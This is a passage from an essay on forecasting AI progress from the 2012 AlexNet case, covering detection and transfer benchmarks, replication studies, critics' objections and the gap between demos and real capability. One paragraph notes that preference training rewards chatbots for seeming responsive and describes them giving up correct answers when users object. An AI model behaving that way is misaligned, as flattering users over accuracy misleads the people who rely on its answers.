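On PASCAL VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 53.7%, while the best earlier system scored 40.4%. The most informative comparison is with a University of Amsterdam system that scored 35.1%, because it used the same program to propose regions but described them with hand-designed features. Without box adjustment, R-CNN scored 50.2%, so the fairer gap is about 15 points rather than 19.

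The team also measured what each ingredient added, using the 2007 edition of the test.

| System | Score on PASCAL VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| Leading detector with hand-designed features | 33.7% |
| R-CNN, network trained on ImageNet only | 46.2% |
| With fine-tuning on PASCAL pictures | 54.2% |
| With adjusted boxes | 58.5% |
| With a deeper network from the 2014 ImageNet contest | 66.0% |

The second row matters most for the Florence question. The network had learned only to label whole photographs, yet its features beat the hand-designed ones by 12.5 points at finding objects. The last row matters too, because it shows that a better ImageNet network also made a better detector, so progress on the contest was carrying over to a task outside it.

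R-CNN was trained on more than a million extra labelled photographs, so its results do not prove that a neural network is the better method when everything else is equal. This is a small objection for a forecaster, because the ability to use those photographs was a large part of what the new method offered. Speed was a bigger drawback in practice, as R-CNN needed 13 seconds per picture on a graphics chip.

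At first, the ImageNet competition itself was a misleading guide to whether the 2012 result would generalise. It added a detection task in 2013, and the winner, again from Amsterdam, relied mainly on hand-designed colour features and used a network only to rescore the results. It scored 22.6%, while a team from the University of Toronto, where AlexNet came from, scored 11.5%, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same test. Girshick and colleagues point out that most of the entries it beat also used networks of AlexNet's type, so results depended heavily on how teams applied them. The winning score in 2014 was 43.9%, though the rules now allowed outside training data.

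### Reusing the features and reproducing the result

R-CNN adapted the network to its new task, but Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) ran a stricter test in *DeCAF*. They trained their own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze its weights, and used the numbers from its late layers as a description of any picture. For each new task, they trained only a simple classifier on these descriptions. If the network had learned only to tell ImageNet's 1,000 categories apart, the descriptions should have been of little use for other tasks.

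| New task | Earlier method | Frozen ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| 101 types of object, 30 training pictures of each | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Species of bird | 56.8% | 58.8% (65.0% with a program that locates body parts) |
| 397 types of scene, such as "diner" or "mosque" | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| Office objects: trained on Amazon product photos, tested on webcam pictures | 11.1% | 52.2% |
| Office objects: trained on good camera pictures, tested on webcam pictures | 38.8% | 91.5% |

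The first three rows compare the reused features with the best published methods, and the margins are small. But those methods were elaborate. The one for scenes, for example, combined a large set of hand-designed features, and a simple classifier using a single set of reused features still beat it. The last two rows use a weaker baseline, the standard features supplied with the dataset. They test a different kind of generalising, in which the objects stay the same and the camera changes. The reused features helped most in these two rows.

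As a control, the team tested the same network with random weights instead of trained ones. Its features did about as well as traditional features, so the trained network's advantage came from what it had learned on ImageNet rather than from the layout of its layers.

DeCAF also provides evidence on whether others could reproduce AlexNet. Its copy got 42.9% of the contest's practice photographs wrong on a single guess, compared with 40.7% for the original. Krizhevsky had helped, so this was not a fully independent check. The 2013 competition was a better check. It drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and most now used deep networks. Nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, including a consultant working alone. By 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used deep networks.

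Nobody directly answered the workshop's question about training. Malik wrote that there was still no convincing theoretical proof that the training procedure finds good weights. But it kept finding them for students, academics and company engineers on many different problems, and researchers stopped waiting for a proof.

### Marcus's objections

Two days after Markoff's article, Gary Marcus published a reply of sorts in The New Yorker, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He agreed that deep learning was useful but thought it addressed only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines. He wrote that it had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and would probably struggle to learn abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". It also had no obvious way to make logical inferences, and was a long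 way from combining knowledge about what objects are, what they are for and how people use them. He added that the most powerful systems then, such as IBM's quiz champion Watson, used techniques like it as one component among many.

None of the experiments above tested these points. Finding dogs, telling birds apart and recognising diners are all perceptual tasks, and a network could do them all without representing the concept of a sibling. Marcus and the enthusiasts could therefore both be right, as they were in 2013 and for several years afterwards.

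His remark about ingredients held up well at first. R-CNN used a conventional program to propose regions and conventional classifiers to score them, and in the speech systems of 2012 a neural network replaced one part of a longer chain. Networks then took over more of the work, and by 2015 a successor to R-CNN also used a network to propose regions. Today's language models often work with search engines and other software, but the model usually determines when to use them.

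The objections about abstract ideas and everyday knowledge held for roughly eight to ten years. GPT-3 could use a word like "sibling" sensibly but not reliably in 2020, and by 2023 ChatGPT could usually answer Cyc's test question about the president's height, which requires linking several facts. Logical inference took longer. Early chatbots often failed at it, and the large improvement came with the reasoning models released from September 2024. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs written in ordinary language, so the objection about logical inference no longer holds as a claim about what neural networks can do.

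Causation is harder to judge. A current model can explain which symptoms a disease produces and why, but researchers still disagree about how much this relies on an internal representation of cause and effect and how much on patterns in human writing. Marcus's criticism was about representation, so a good answer to a medical question does not fully refute it.

The networks of 2012 never acquired the abilities Marcus said they lacked. Their successors did, after changes in design, computing power and, above all, training material, which came to include a large share of everything people have written. Whether this refutes him depends on whether "deep learning" means the technique of 2012 or the whole line of work that grew from it. His view had changed little by 2018, when he called deep learning "a terrific tool" in Nautilus for some problems, particularly recognising things like syllables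 and objects, but no panacea.

For someone forecasting in 2012, his article was a good guide to the next five years but a poor one to the next fifteen. It correctly described what the evidence did not yet cover, but it gave no basis for predicting how long that gap would last. The phrase "no obvious ways" of doing something describes only current ideas, which may change.

### A new test set for an old contest

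AlexNet's success had a limit even on the kind of photographs it was trained on, but researchers didn't measure it for years. They had been tuning networks against the same ImageNet photographs since the contest began. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the networks on new photographs of the same kind. They collected 10,000 from Flickr, the photo-sharing site behind the original set, chose pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

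Every network did worse, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The figures below count only a program's first guess.

| Program | Original photographs | New photographs | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet (152 layers) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

When five guesses were allowed, the best network of 2018 fell from 96% on the old photographs to 90% on the new ones, about the level of the contest winners of 2013 and 2014. The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old photographs, the newest should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. The fall was also too large to be explained by chance, which accounts for about one point in either direction with 10,000 photographs.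 Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to the way Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. The team had used the share of workers who agreed that a label fitted a photograph. With only around ten workers per photograph, some unclear photographs from Flickr scored well by luck and ended up in the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

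The programs ranked in almost the same order on the new photographs. AlexNet's lead over hand-designed features was 21.4 points on the old set and 19.9 on the new one, although the hand-designed program was a reconstruction that fell well short of the published results for its type. The 2012 contest had therefore picked the right winner. The results are less reassuring about using the winning programs on customers' pictures, which nobody screens, because a difference in clarity too slight for a careful team to notice accounted for most of a drop of about a dozen points in accuracy.

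### The forecast about radiologists

Hinton made the best-known forecast to come out of this success. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. His reasoning seemed sound because radiologists study digital images, hospitals hold millions of these images along with experts' interpretations, and deep learning had just greatly improved image recognition.

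Both deadlines have passed. Part of the forecast came true early, when a network called CheXNet beat a small panel of radiologists in 2017 at spotting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays. But demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American residency programmes offered 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, a record and 4% more than the year before. Vacancies were also at a record level, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

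Mousa gives several reasons. A network trained at one hospital often does markedly worse on scans from another, just as ImageNet models did worse on new photographs, but here the errors can harm patients. Most products look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. One study also found that radiologists spend only about a third of their working time reading scans, and the rest on things like talking to patients and other doctors. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

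### Tests to take from the case

The most useful method to copy is Malik's advice to Hinton, which was to ask a sceptic, before the evidence comes in, to name a task and a dataset that would change their mind. PASCAL VOC suited this purpose because the field already trusted it, progress on it had stalled, and AlexNet's makers had not helped create it. The test loses its value if an enthusiast picks the task after seeing what the system does well.

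Results on that task are easier to interpret when a comparison changes one part of the system and keeps the rest the same, as R-CNN did with its regions. The effect of extra training data needs a separate check. A system that wins because it can use data its rivals cannot may still be the better choice, but only for tasks where such data exist.

The next check is how many groups have got the method to work without its inventors. A year is a reasonable time to allow. Earlier failures are weak evidence against the method, because some good teams did badly with neural networks at object detection in 2013. If only the inventors can make it work after a year or two, the result is probably fragile.

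It also helps to ask what work the new method removes, and whether the next field still needs that work done. Anyone could have asked this in November 2012 without running an experiment. Deep networks automated the design of features, which was the main obstacle in vision and speech. In the Merck contest, chemists' software had already done much of that work, and the gain was correspondingly modest.

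If a system is already in use elsewhere, it helps to test it on new examples from the place where you mean to use it. If several systems rank in the same order on those examples as in published results, the published rankings are a fair guide to which one to choose. Their accuracy may still differ from the published figures, so you will probably need to measure it yourself.

A forecast about jobs also requires listing what a person does in a week, marking the tasks that the system has performed on new examples, and counting the hours the remaining tasks take.

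## Where the comparison with 2012 holds and where it fails

Evans compared generative AI with AlexNet because he saw a similar change of method in both. The comparison supports a forecast only if the similarities are real and are the ones that made AlexNet's method spread.

### Evans's argument, premise by premise

Evans starts by claiming that machine learning turned tasks that people can do but can't describe from "logic problems into statistics problems". This is a fair account of machine learning, but much of the change came before 2012. Statistical methods began to dominate language processing in the 1990s, according to Ari Schulman's essay in The New Atlantis, and AlexNet's rivals in the ImageNet contest also learned from examples. AlexNet's contribution was to remove the need to design features by hand. The closest parallel in 2022 is that language models removed the need to gather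 a dataset and train a system for each new task.

The next premise, that machine learning went on to uses that looked nothing like the demos, is only partly true. Evans gives the example of software that listens to a hundred million customer-service calls and picks out the angry customers. But many lasting uses look very much like the demos. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) lists places where computer vision ended up, including face detection in phones, image tagging in Google Photos and medical image analysis.

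AlexNet is also a case that people remember because its method spread. Evans mentions that an earlier wave of enthusiasm for chatbots, by contrast, had largely faded, and that Amazon had just cut the team behind its Alexa assistant. One success shows that a method can spread from a contest into the wider economy, but a forecaster can't infer from it how often this happens.

Evans describes generation as recognition in reverse, which he admits is a huge simplification. It leaves out an important difference. An image classifier picks from a fixed list in which one label is officially right, whereas a generator can answer a request in countless ways, and an answer can fit the pattern perfectly and still be false. When Evans asked ChatGPT for his biography, it produced one in which he had worked at the consultancy Bain, founded a company and written books. None of this was true, though he thought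 it was an extremely accurate picture of what such biographies usually contain.

His conclusion, that the important uses of pattern generation would also look unlike the demos, has a mixed record so far. *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) lists marketing, customer support, back-office processes and coding among the first uses to work, with emphasis on coding. People were already trying to get ChatGPT to write code in its first fortnight, so the most successful early business use did resemble a demo. Evans's explanation is that companies automate the obvious things first and that innovation takes longer. This is plausible, but unless the prediction has a deadline it can't fail, because anyone can say it is too early for surprising uses to have appeared.

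### Schulman's reasons for thinking this wave was different

In summer 2023 Schulman, the former Cyc engineer, started instead from the sceptics' best evidence, which is that since the 1950s one impressive AI system after another had turned out to be narrow, brittle or dependent on hidden human labour. He then listed his reasons for thinking the new systems were different. A fair test of each reason is whether it could also have applied to an earlier system that disappointed people.

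His best reason is the range of tasks one system could do. GPT-4 scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on most of the major academic tests, and it could also explain, in a Shakespearean sonnet, how to apply for a green card. No earlier system had a comparable range. AlexNet needed further training for each new task, so on this point the case for the 2022–23 wave is stronger than the case for AlexNet was in 2012.

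Schulman goes too far, though, when he treats ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and a team of football-playing robots at Google DeepMind as a single technology. The robots learned by trial and error in simulation, and most image generators relied on diffusion. These systems share some components, but a good chatbot is weak evidence that robots will soon be good too.

His next reason is the grasp of context, which he illustrates with the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet." People see at once that "it" means the raincoat, because a wet bathtub needs no special treatment. ChatGPT usually got this right too, but a program could do so by always choosing the first noun. If the ending becomes "because it was empty", then "it" means the bathtub, and that rule fails. A system's answers count as evidence that it uses context only if it gets both versions right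 over many such pairs.

Researchers had learned to be careful about this with an earlier model, Google's BERT. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT on questions that each gave a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, only one of which made the argument work. For instance, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption would then be that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one that they all do. BERT chose the correct assumption 77% of the time, three percentage points below untrained people.

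Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason, which should have made the questions impossible, but BERT still scored 71%. It was using words such as "not", which appeared more often in the correct assumption than in the wrong one. When they rebuilt the test so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's accuracy dropped to chance. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient, language researcher Benjamin Heinzerling compared BERT to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its handler's involuntary movements.

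Even if a test contains cues that hint at the answers, a model may be able to pass it without them. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, found that BERT used such cues in a test of everyday cause and effect. When they balanced the test to make the cues useless, BERT did about as well as before. A newer model, RoBERTa, did not seem to depend on the cues. So Schulman may well have been right about ChatGPT and context, but his examples couldn't establish it.

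Responsiveness is the weakest of his main reasons. He quotes the writer Mark Halpern, who argued in 2006 that the sign of thinking is a responsive answer rather than a correct one. But people found even ELIZA responsive, though this 1960s chatbot mostly turned the user's words into questions. Users confided in it even after its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, told them that it understood nothing. ChatGPT did more, since it could bring in relevant facts that the user had not mentioned. Yet OpenAI had trained it on people's preferences between answers, which rewards seeming responsive whether or not the answer is right. One test is to tell the system that a correct answer is wrong. If it apologises and changes the answer, it is responding to the user's displeasure rather than to the question.

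Schulman also thought the systems' mistakes, such as hands with too many fingers, looked like those of an alien intelligence rather than a poor imitation of intelligence. This seems hard to test, because a poor imitation would make strange mistakes too. More usefully, he mentions in passing that The New York Times had trained tiny language models on an ordinary laptop in a few hours, including one that wrote Star Trek scripts. The results were much less convincing than ChatGPT's, but they showed that people other than the inventors could get the method to work, which was one of the questions raised in Florence in 2012.

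### A contest and a chat window

The two events produced different kinds of evidence. The ImageNet organisers have still not published the answers to their test photographs, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), so researchers usually test their programs on a smaller set of practice photographs. ChatGPT's users wrote their own questions and judged the answers themselves. A million people trying whatever occurs to them will cover far more than 1,000 categories of photograph, but their judgements did not produce a score that anyone could compare with another system's.

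AlexNet beat the runner-up on the ImageNet benchmark by about ten percentage points. ChatGPT had no published margin over earlier models, and the people who built it did not think they had one to publish. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously", and that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. A colleague added that standard benchmarks showed little difference between ChatGPT and those models. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models for developers were "fundamentally the same technology".

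The order in which people were convinced also differed. Evans recalls that in 2012 vision researchers got excited first, then the rest of AI, then the rest of the technology industry. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that AlexNet was the only deep-learning entry that year. To switch over the next two years, the field therefore had to give up working systems of another kind, and that sacrifice is good evidence that the new method was better at what researchers were trying to do. The evidence is imperfect because researchers also start to favour tests that suit a method once it becomes popular, such as those with plenty of data.

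The public was the first to take up ChatGPT, and Leike told Heaven that OpenAI's staff did not understand what was driving its popularity. Someone who signs up for a free chatbot gives up nothing, so millions of sign-ups are strong evidence that it is easy to use but much weaker evidence of what it can do.

The difference with the most lasting consequences is how output is scored. Evans illustrated it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that found moves in the board game Go that experts considered original. It could do this because it played itself a huge number of times, and the rules of Go determined which moves led to a win. Evans contrasted this with the proverbial monkeys at typewriters, who might produce something better than Shakespeare but couldn't tell which page it was on. Most writing has the same problem, because the closest thing to a score is someone's opinion, and OpenAI had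 to pay people to give their opinions.

However, a computer can score some of what a language model writes. It can run a program to see if it works, or check a sum. By May 2026, Evans had added this to his rule for what AI can automate, which now covers anything with enough training data and anything "where verification is scalable". The addition fits the benchmark results since 2024, in which reasoning models improved fastest on mathematics and programming. A forecaster could have used the same distinction in December 2022 to see that the comparison with ImageNet was strongest for tasks where a machine can easily check the answer, most obviously coding.

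### The "ImageNet moment" of 2018

Sebastian Ruder, who worked on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language), had made the comparison four years before Evans, in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), but he meant something more specific. He thought ImageNet mattered less for AlexNet's winning margin than for transfer, the reuse of what a network had learned on ImageNet for other tasks such as object detection. He thought NLP was about to see the same kind of transfer.

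Until then, most language systems had reused very little from earlier training. Researchers trained "word vectors", lists of numbers that each represent a word, on a large body of text and used them as the first layer of a new network. The network had to learn everything else from the labelled examples for its own task, including how context changes a word's meaning. Ruder compared this to starting a vision system with knowledge of only edges.

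He set two criteria for an "ImageNet for language". It needed to be large, with millions of training examples, and it needed to be representative of the problems that the field was trying to solve. He then went through the candidates:

| Training task | Examples available in 2018 | Ruder's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a paragraph | Over 100,000 | Models could score well by matching superficial patterns |
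| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 570,000 | A model could get about 67% right without reading the first sentence |
| Translation | 40 million English–French pairs | Plentiful, but only for popular pairs of languages |
| Predicting the next word | No practical limit | Needs grammar, meaning and some knowledge of the world |

Next-word prediction became the dominant training task because it met both criteria. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model must have learned which words describe food and that "but" signals a contrast. The training data needs no manual labelling.

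His evidence came from three systems of that year: ELMo, ULMFiT and the "OpenAI transformer", the first of the models that led to GPT-3. Each had set records on several language tasks by reusing a pretrained language model. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained one network to predict each word from the words before it and another from the words after it. They then froze both networks, ran new sentences through them and recorded the numbers every layer produced for each word. An existing system for another task could add a weighted mixture of these numbers to its usual input, learning the weights as it trained. The word "play" would therefore get different numbers in a sentence about football than in one about the theatre.

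Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing systems for six tasks and set a new record on all of them. They reported the gains as reductions in error compared with the same system without ELMo. The last column below instead compares the error with that of the best earlier result, as the ImageNet contest did. Error here means 100 minus the score.

| Task | Best earlier score | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Cut in error from adding ELMo | Cut in error from best earlier score |
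|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a paragraph | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 25% | 9% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 6% | 1% |
| Working out who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17% | 16% |
| Finding words that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 10% | 10% |
| Finding names | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% | 4% |
| Rating the sentiment of film reviews | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 7% | 2% |

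AlexNet cut the best rival's error by about 40%, while ELMo's largest cut on the same measure was 16%. If an "ImageNet moment" meant a huge winning margin, language had not had one. Ruder was impressed that adding ELMo improved six different systems, which is better evidence of generalising than a single large win.

Ruder had helped to build ULMFiT, which reused a whole pretrained network instead of only its outputs. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) trained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued training it on text from the new task, such as film reviews, and then trained it to sort that text into categories. In the last stage they adjusted only the top layers at first and gradually included the lower ones, because retraining every layer at once tends to erase what the model learned from Wikipedia.

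ULMFiT beat the best earlier results on all six datasets, though on the smallest the improvement could have been luck. The advertised cut in error of 18% to 24% applies to three of the six, and on two others the cut was 5% or less. More importantly, with 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network with a hundred times as many labels. Needing fewer labels was also what had made ImageNet networks so useful to people with few pictures of their own. However, the results did not yet justify the word "universal" in the method's full name, because all six datasets involved sorting texts into categories.

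Ruder had an obvious interest in this approach succeeding, but he made a testable prediction. He wrote that within a year, people working on language would very likely download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. He was right. Google released BERT that autumn, and by the following summer Heinzerling could write that it was "almost a cliché" to find BERT doing surprisingly well on any dataset.

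Ruder's doubts held up less well than his forecast. He thought a single model was badly equipped for tasks such as following the characters through a story, and that most common sense was hard to learn from text alone. Much larger models, still pretrained mainly by predicting text, later did well at both. The BERT results show that his caution was reasonable in 2018, because a method can take over a field by raising scores before anyone knows how much of the rise comes from understanding the task.

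### Breakthrough or public arrival

If Ruder was right about 2018, ChatGPT looks more like the point when the public noticed a breakthrough than the breakthrough itself. For language, 2018 is the closer match to what made 2012 important to researchers. In both years, a new method beat established ones on tests the field already used, other groups reproduced it quickly, and specialists changed how they worked. On this reading, experts were convinced before the public in both cases, by about four years in the case of language.

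Two things count against settling entirely on 2018. First, a model of that year still needed labelled examples and a programmer for each new task, so Evans's question about what an ordinary company might do with one could not have arisen before GPT-3 in 2020. Second, ChatGPT's extra training mattered more than "same technology" suggests. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told Heaven that the added conversational data had made a big difference, and Leike called the improvement in helpfulness "amazing progress". The case for 2022 is stronger for image generators, because OpenAI first showed DALL·E only in January 2021 and the pictures improved greatly over the next year and a half.

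Like ChatGPT, AlexNet drew partly on earlier work, since LeCun had built similar networks in the 1990s. But no 1990s network could have matched AlexNet's score, whereas a developer could have built something close to ChatGPT in the spring of 2022 from models OpenAI already had.

The forecast depends on the chosen starting date. Evans observed that a decade after AlexNet, every big company was using machine learning. If generative AI follows the same timetable, every big company should be using it by 2028 counting from 2018, or by 2032 counting from 2022. A forecaster who doesn't fix the starting date in advance can claim early success or ask for more time, depending on what happens.

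### Speech and robotics

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* notes that people in other fields now use "ImageNet moment" for almost any major advance. They mean different things by the term, and the advances they apply it to have had different results.

Speech recognition got a better method and a widely reusable model about ten years apart. Deep networks had already cut its errors by 2012, before most vision researchers took them seriously. Yet in 2020 a group working mainly on Russian reported in The Gradient's *Towards an ImageNet Moment for Speech-to-Text* that such a moment had "so far not been found". The group wanted useful models that people could build quickly on a small budget. Its follow-up in The Gradient, *A Speech-To-Text Practitioner’s Criticisms of Industry and Academia*, held both academia and industry partly responsible for the delay. In September 2022,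 OpenAI released something close to what the group wanted. Whisper is a free speech recogniser that handles dozens of languages without further training. It was cheap to reuse, though training it on 680,000 hours of audio was not cheap.

In robotics, the claim of an ImageNet moment was about data. Vuong and Sanketi (2023), in *Scaling up learning across many different robot types*, announced that Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories had pooled more than a million recorded attempts at tasks from 22 types of robot. Changing one detail of a robot, its task or its surroundings often meant training again from scratch, and the laboratories wanted to solve this problem, which computer vision had largely left behind. Analytics India Magazine's *Google DeepMind Open-Sources Largest-Ever Robotics Dataset* declared that "The ImageNet moment for robotics has arrived".

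More than two years later, the industry's claims about robots were modest. In *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that executives at a Fortune conference called videos of robots doing backflips a misleading sign of progress. They said the real advance was in robots' ability to think for themselves, and that robots were close to coping with door handles. The executives had products to sell, so they probably weren't understating what robots could do.

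The 2023 announcement resembles Fei-Fei Li's release of ImageNet in 2009 more than AlexNet's victory in 2012. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* traces the progress in recognising objects to a large shared dataset and then a contest that scored everyone on it. A contest is harder to arrange for robots. Any laboratory can download the same 100,000 test photographs, but robots have to be tested in physical places such as kitchens, and two laboratories with different robots and different doors will struggle to compare results. The announcement could have avoided most of the ambiguity with a prediction in Ruder's style, such as a year by which most robotics laboratories would start from a shared pretrained model instead of training their own.

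## Working out what a demo does and does not show

A demo shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions its makers chose. Buyers and forecasters usually want to know how often it will succeed and what else it can do. To judge that, they also need to know about the failures, which demos usually leave out.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a system succeeds one time in ten. The chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so anyone who tries it twenty times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one success to film. In general, if the chance of success on each try is p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

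| Success rate per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to be a good one that succeeds 90% of the time or a poor one that succeeds 10% of the time. If it succeeds on a single try that nobody selected, the viewer should be 90% sure it is the good one. If the success is the best of twenty tries, the viewer should be only 53% sure, because a poor system would probably also succeed at least once in twenty tries.

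Demos can be selected for quality without anyone cheating, because people share the best answers. If each of the million people who tried ChatGPT in its first week had asked one question, an answer good enough to come up only once in 100,000 tries would have appeared about ten times.

The same problem affects news of AI solving open problems in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models tried. To supply a denominator, they chose 68 unsolved conjectures in advance, all from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours, to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra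 resolved two of the 68, and four other leading models resolved none.

The team then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. It resolved five conjectures in all, at a total cost of over $220,000. It disproved one from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". If OpenAI had announced only that result, the announcement would have been true and remarkable, but readers would not have learned that two of the four attempts at that conjecture failed, or that 63 of the other conjectures remained open.

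The simple formula assumes the same chance of success on every try, but these attempts also show how much that chance can vary between problems. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in six out of six attempts, another in four out of four, and two more in one out of three. All 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. An average success rate would describe hardly any of these conjectures well, so it is more useful to know the rate on problems like the ones you need to solve.

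The denominator of a success rate can mislead too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI system that screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Human experts judged the results and classed 13 problems, or 1.9%, as addressed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports similar success rates, of one to two percent, in a database of AI attempts. But in eight of the 13 cases the AI had found an already published solution, so at most five solutions were new. Some of the 700 problems were therefore not open when the AI screened them, which makes the denominator doubtful as well.

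### What to ask about a demo

Four questions cover most of what a viewer can't see:

- Who chose the inputs? If the makers did, ask to try your own, and pick them before you know what the system does well.
- How many attempts did it take? Count abandoned prompts and discarded examples as well as repeated runs.
- What did the editing change? Cuts can hide delays and failures, and the request that viewers hear may differ from the one the system received.
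- Did people help? They may have typed hints, corrected mistakes or operated the machine themselves.

Google's viral AI video raises all four. Released on 6 December 2023 to introduce the Gemini model, it shows someone drawing, doing tricks and chatting aloud while the AI appears to watch and reply. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video's description said only that Google had sped up the responses. Google later confirmed that the model had received still images and typed text, not live video or speech. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post by one of Google's creative directors, had explained this from the start, but the video alone gave a different impression.

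| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini identifies the duck's material after hearing it squeak | Showed a still picture and typed that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
| Ball and cups | Gemini follows the ball as someone moves the cups | Gave the ball's starting place and two worked examples, then showed stills of a new swap |
| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game | Supplied the rules, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

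Fortune (2023) reported that Google vice president Sissie Hsiao, speaking at a conference five days after the launch, insisted that "all the prompts and the model responses are real". This is compatible with the BBC's account, since the responses were real but Google had done part of the work that viewers credited to Gemini.

Chen also admitted that Gemini didn't always get the cup trick right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused it to make mistakes. He gave no count, so readers couldn't tell whether it succeeded nine times in ten or one time in ten.

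Gemini still showed some ability even after discounting the help it was given. It worked out from still images which two cups had changed places, and it could tell which country a finger was pointing at. The BBC thought this put it roughly level with GPT-4. The film's apparent advance was live conversation about video, and there was no evidence for that.

An American advertising watchdog later asked Google whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. Google agreed to remove the video from search results and keep it only beside the post explaining how it was made (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). The watchdog did not rule on the claims.

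By December 2024, paying ChatGPT users could talk with it about live video from their phones. The Gemini film misrepresented what the technology could do in 2023 but gave a fair idea of what it could do a year later. Anyone who concluded from the editing that such a system was far off would also have been wrong.

Human help was the main issue when 1X Technologies began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot meant to do housework. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal reporter who watched Neo take two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fall over while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling the robot. Fortune (2025) reported that Neo had done none of the tasks in the reporter's test by itself.

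The test showed that Neo's hands and joints can manage some chores, slowly, when a person controls them, but it gave no evidence that software could do the same. 1X was open about the human control and planned to have employees steer the robot through harder chores in customers' homes, partly to train it. Buyers might still get their dishes cleaned, but they would be paying for a remote worker who could see into their kitchen.

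Other companies are less open. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a speaker on stage who asked his humanoid robot for a hug and got one, while an operator hidden from the audience controlled its every movement. The New Atlantis traces the trick back to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" of 1770 with a human player inside.

### Performance, competence and the ELIZA effect

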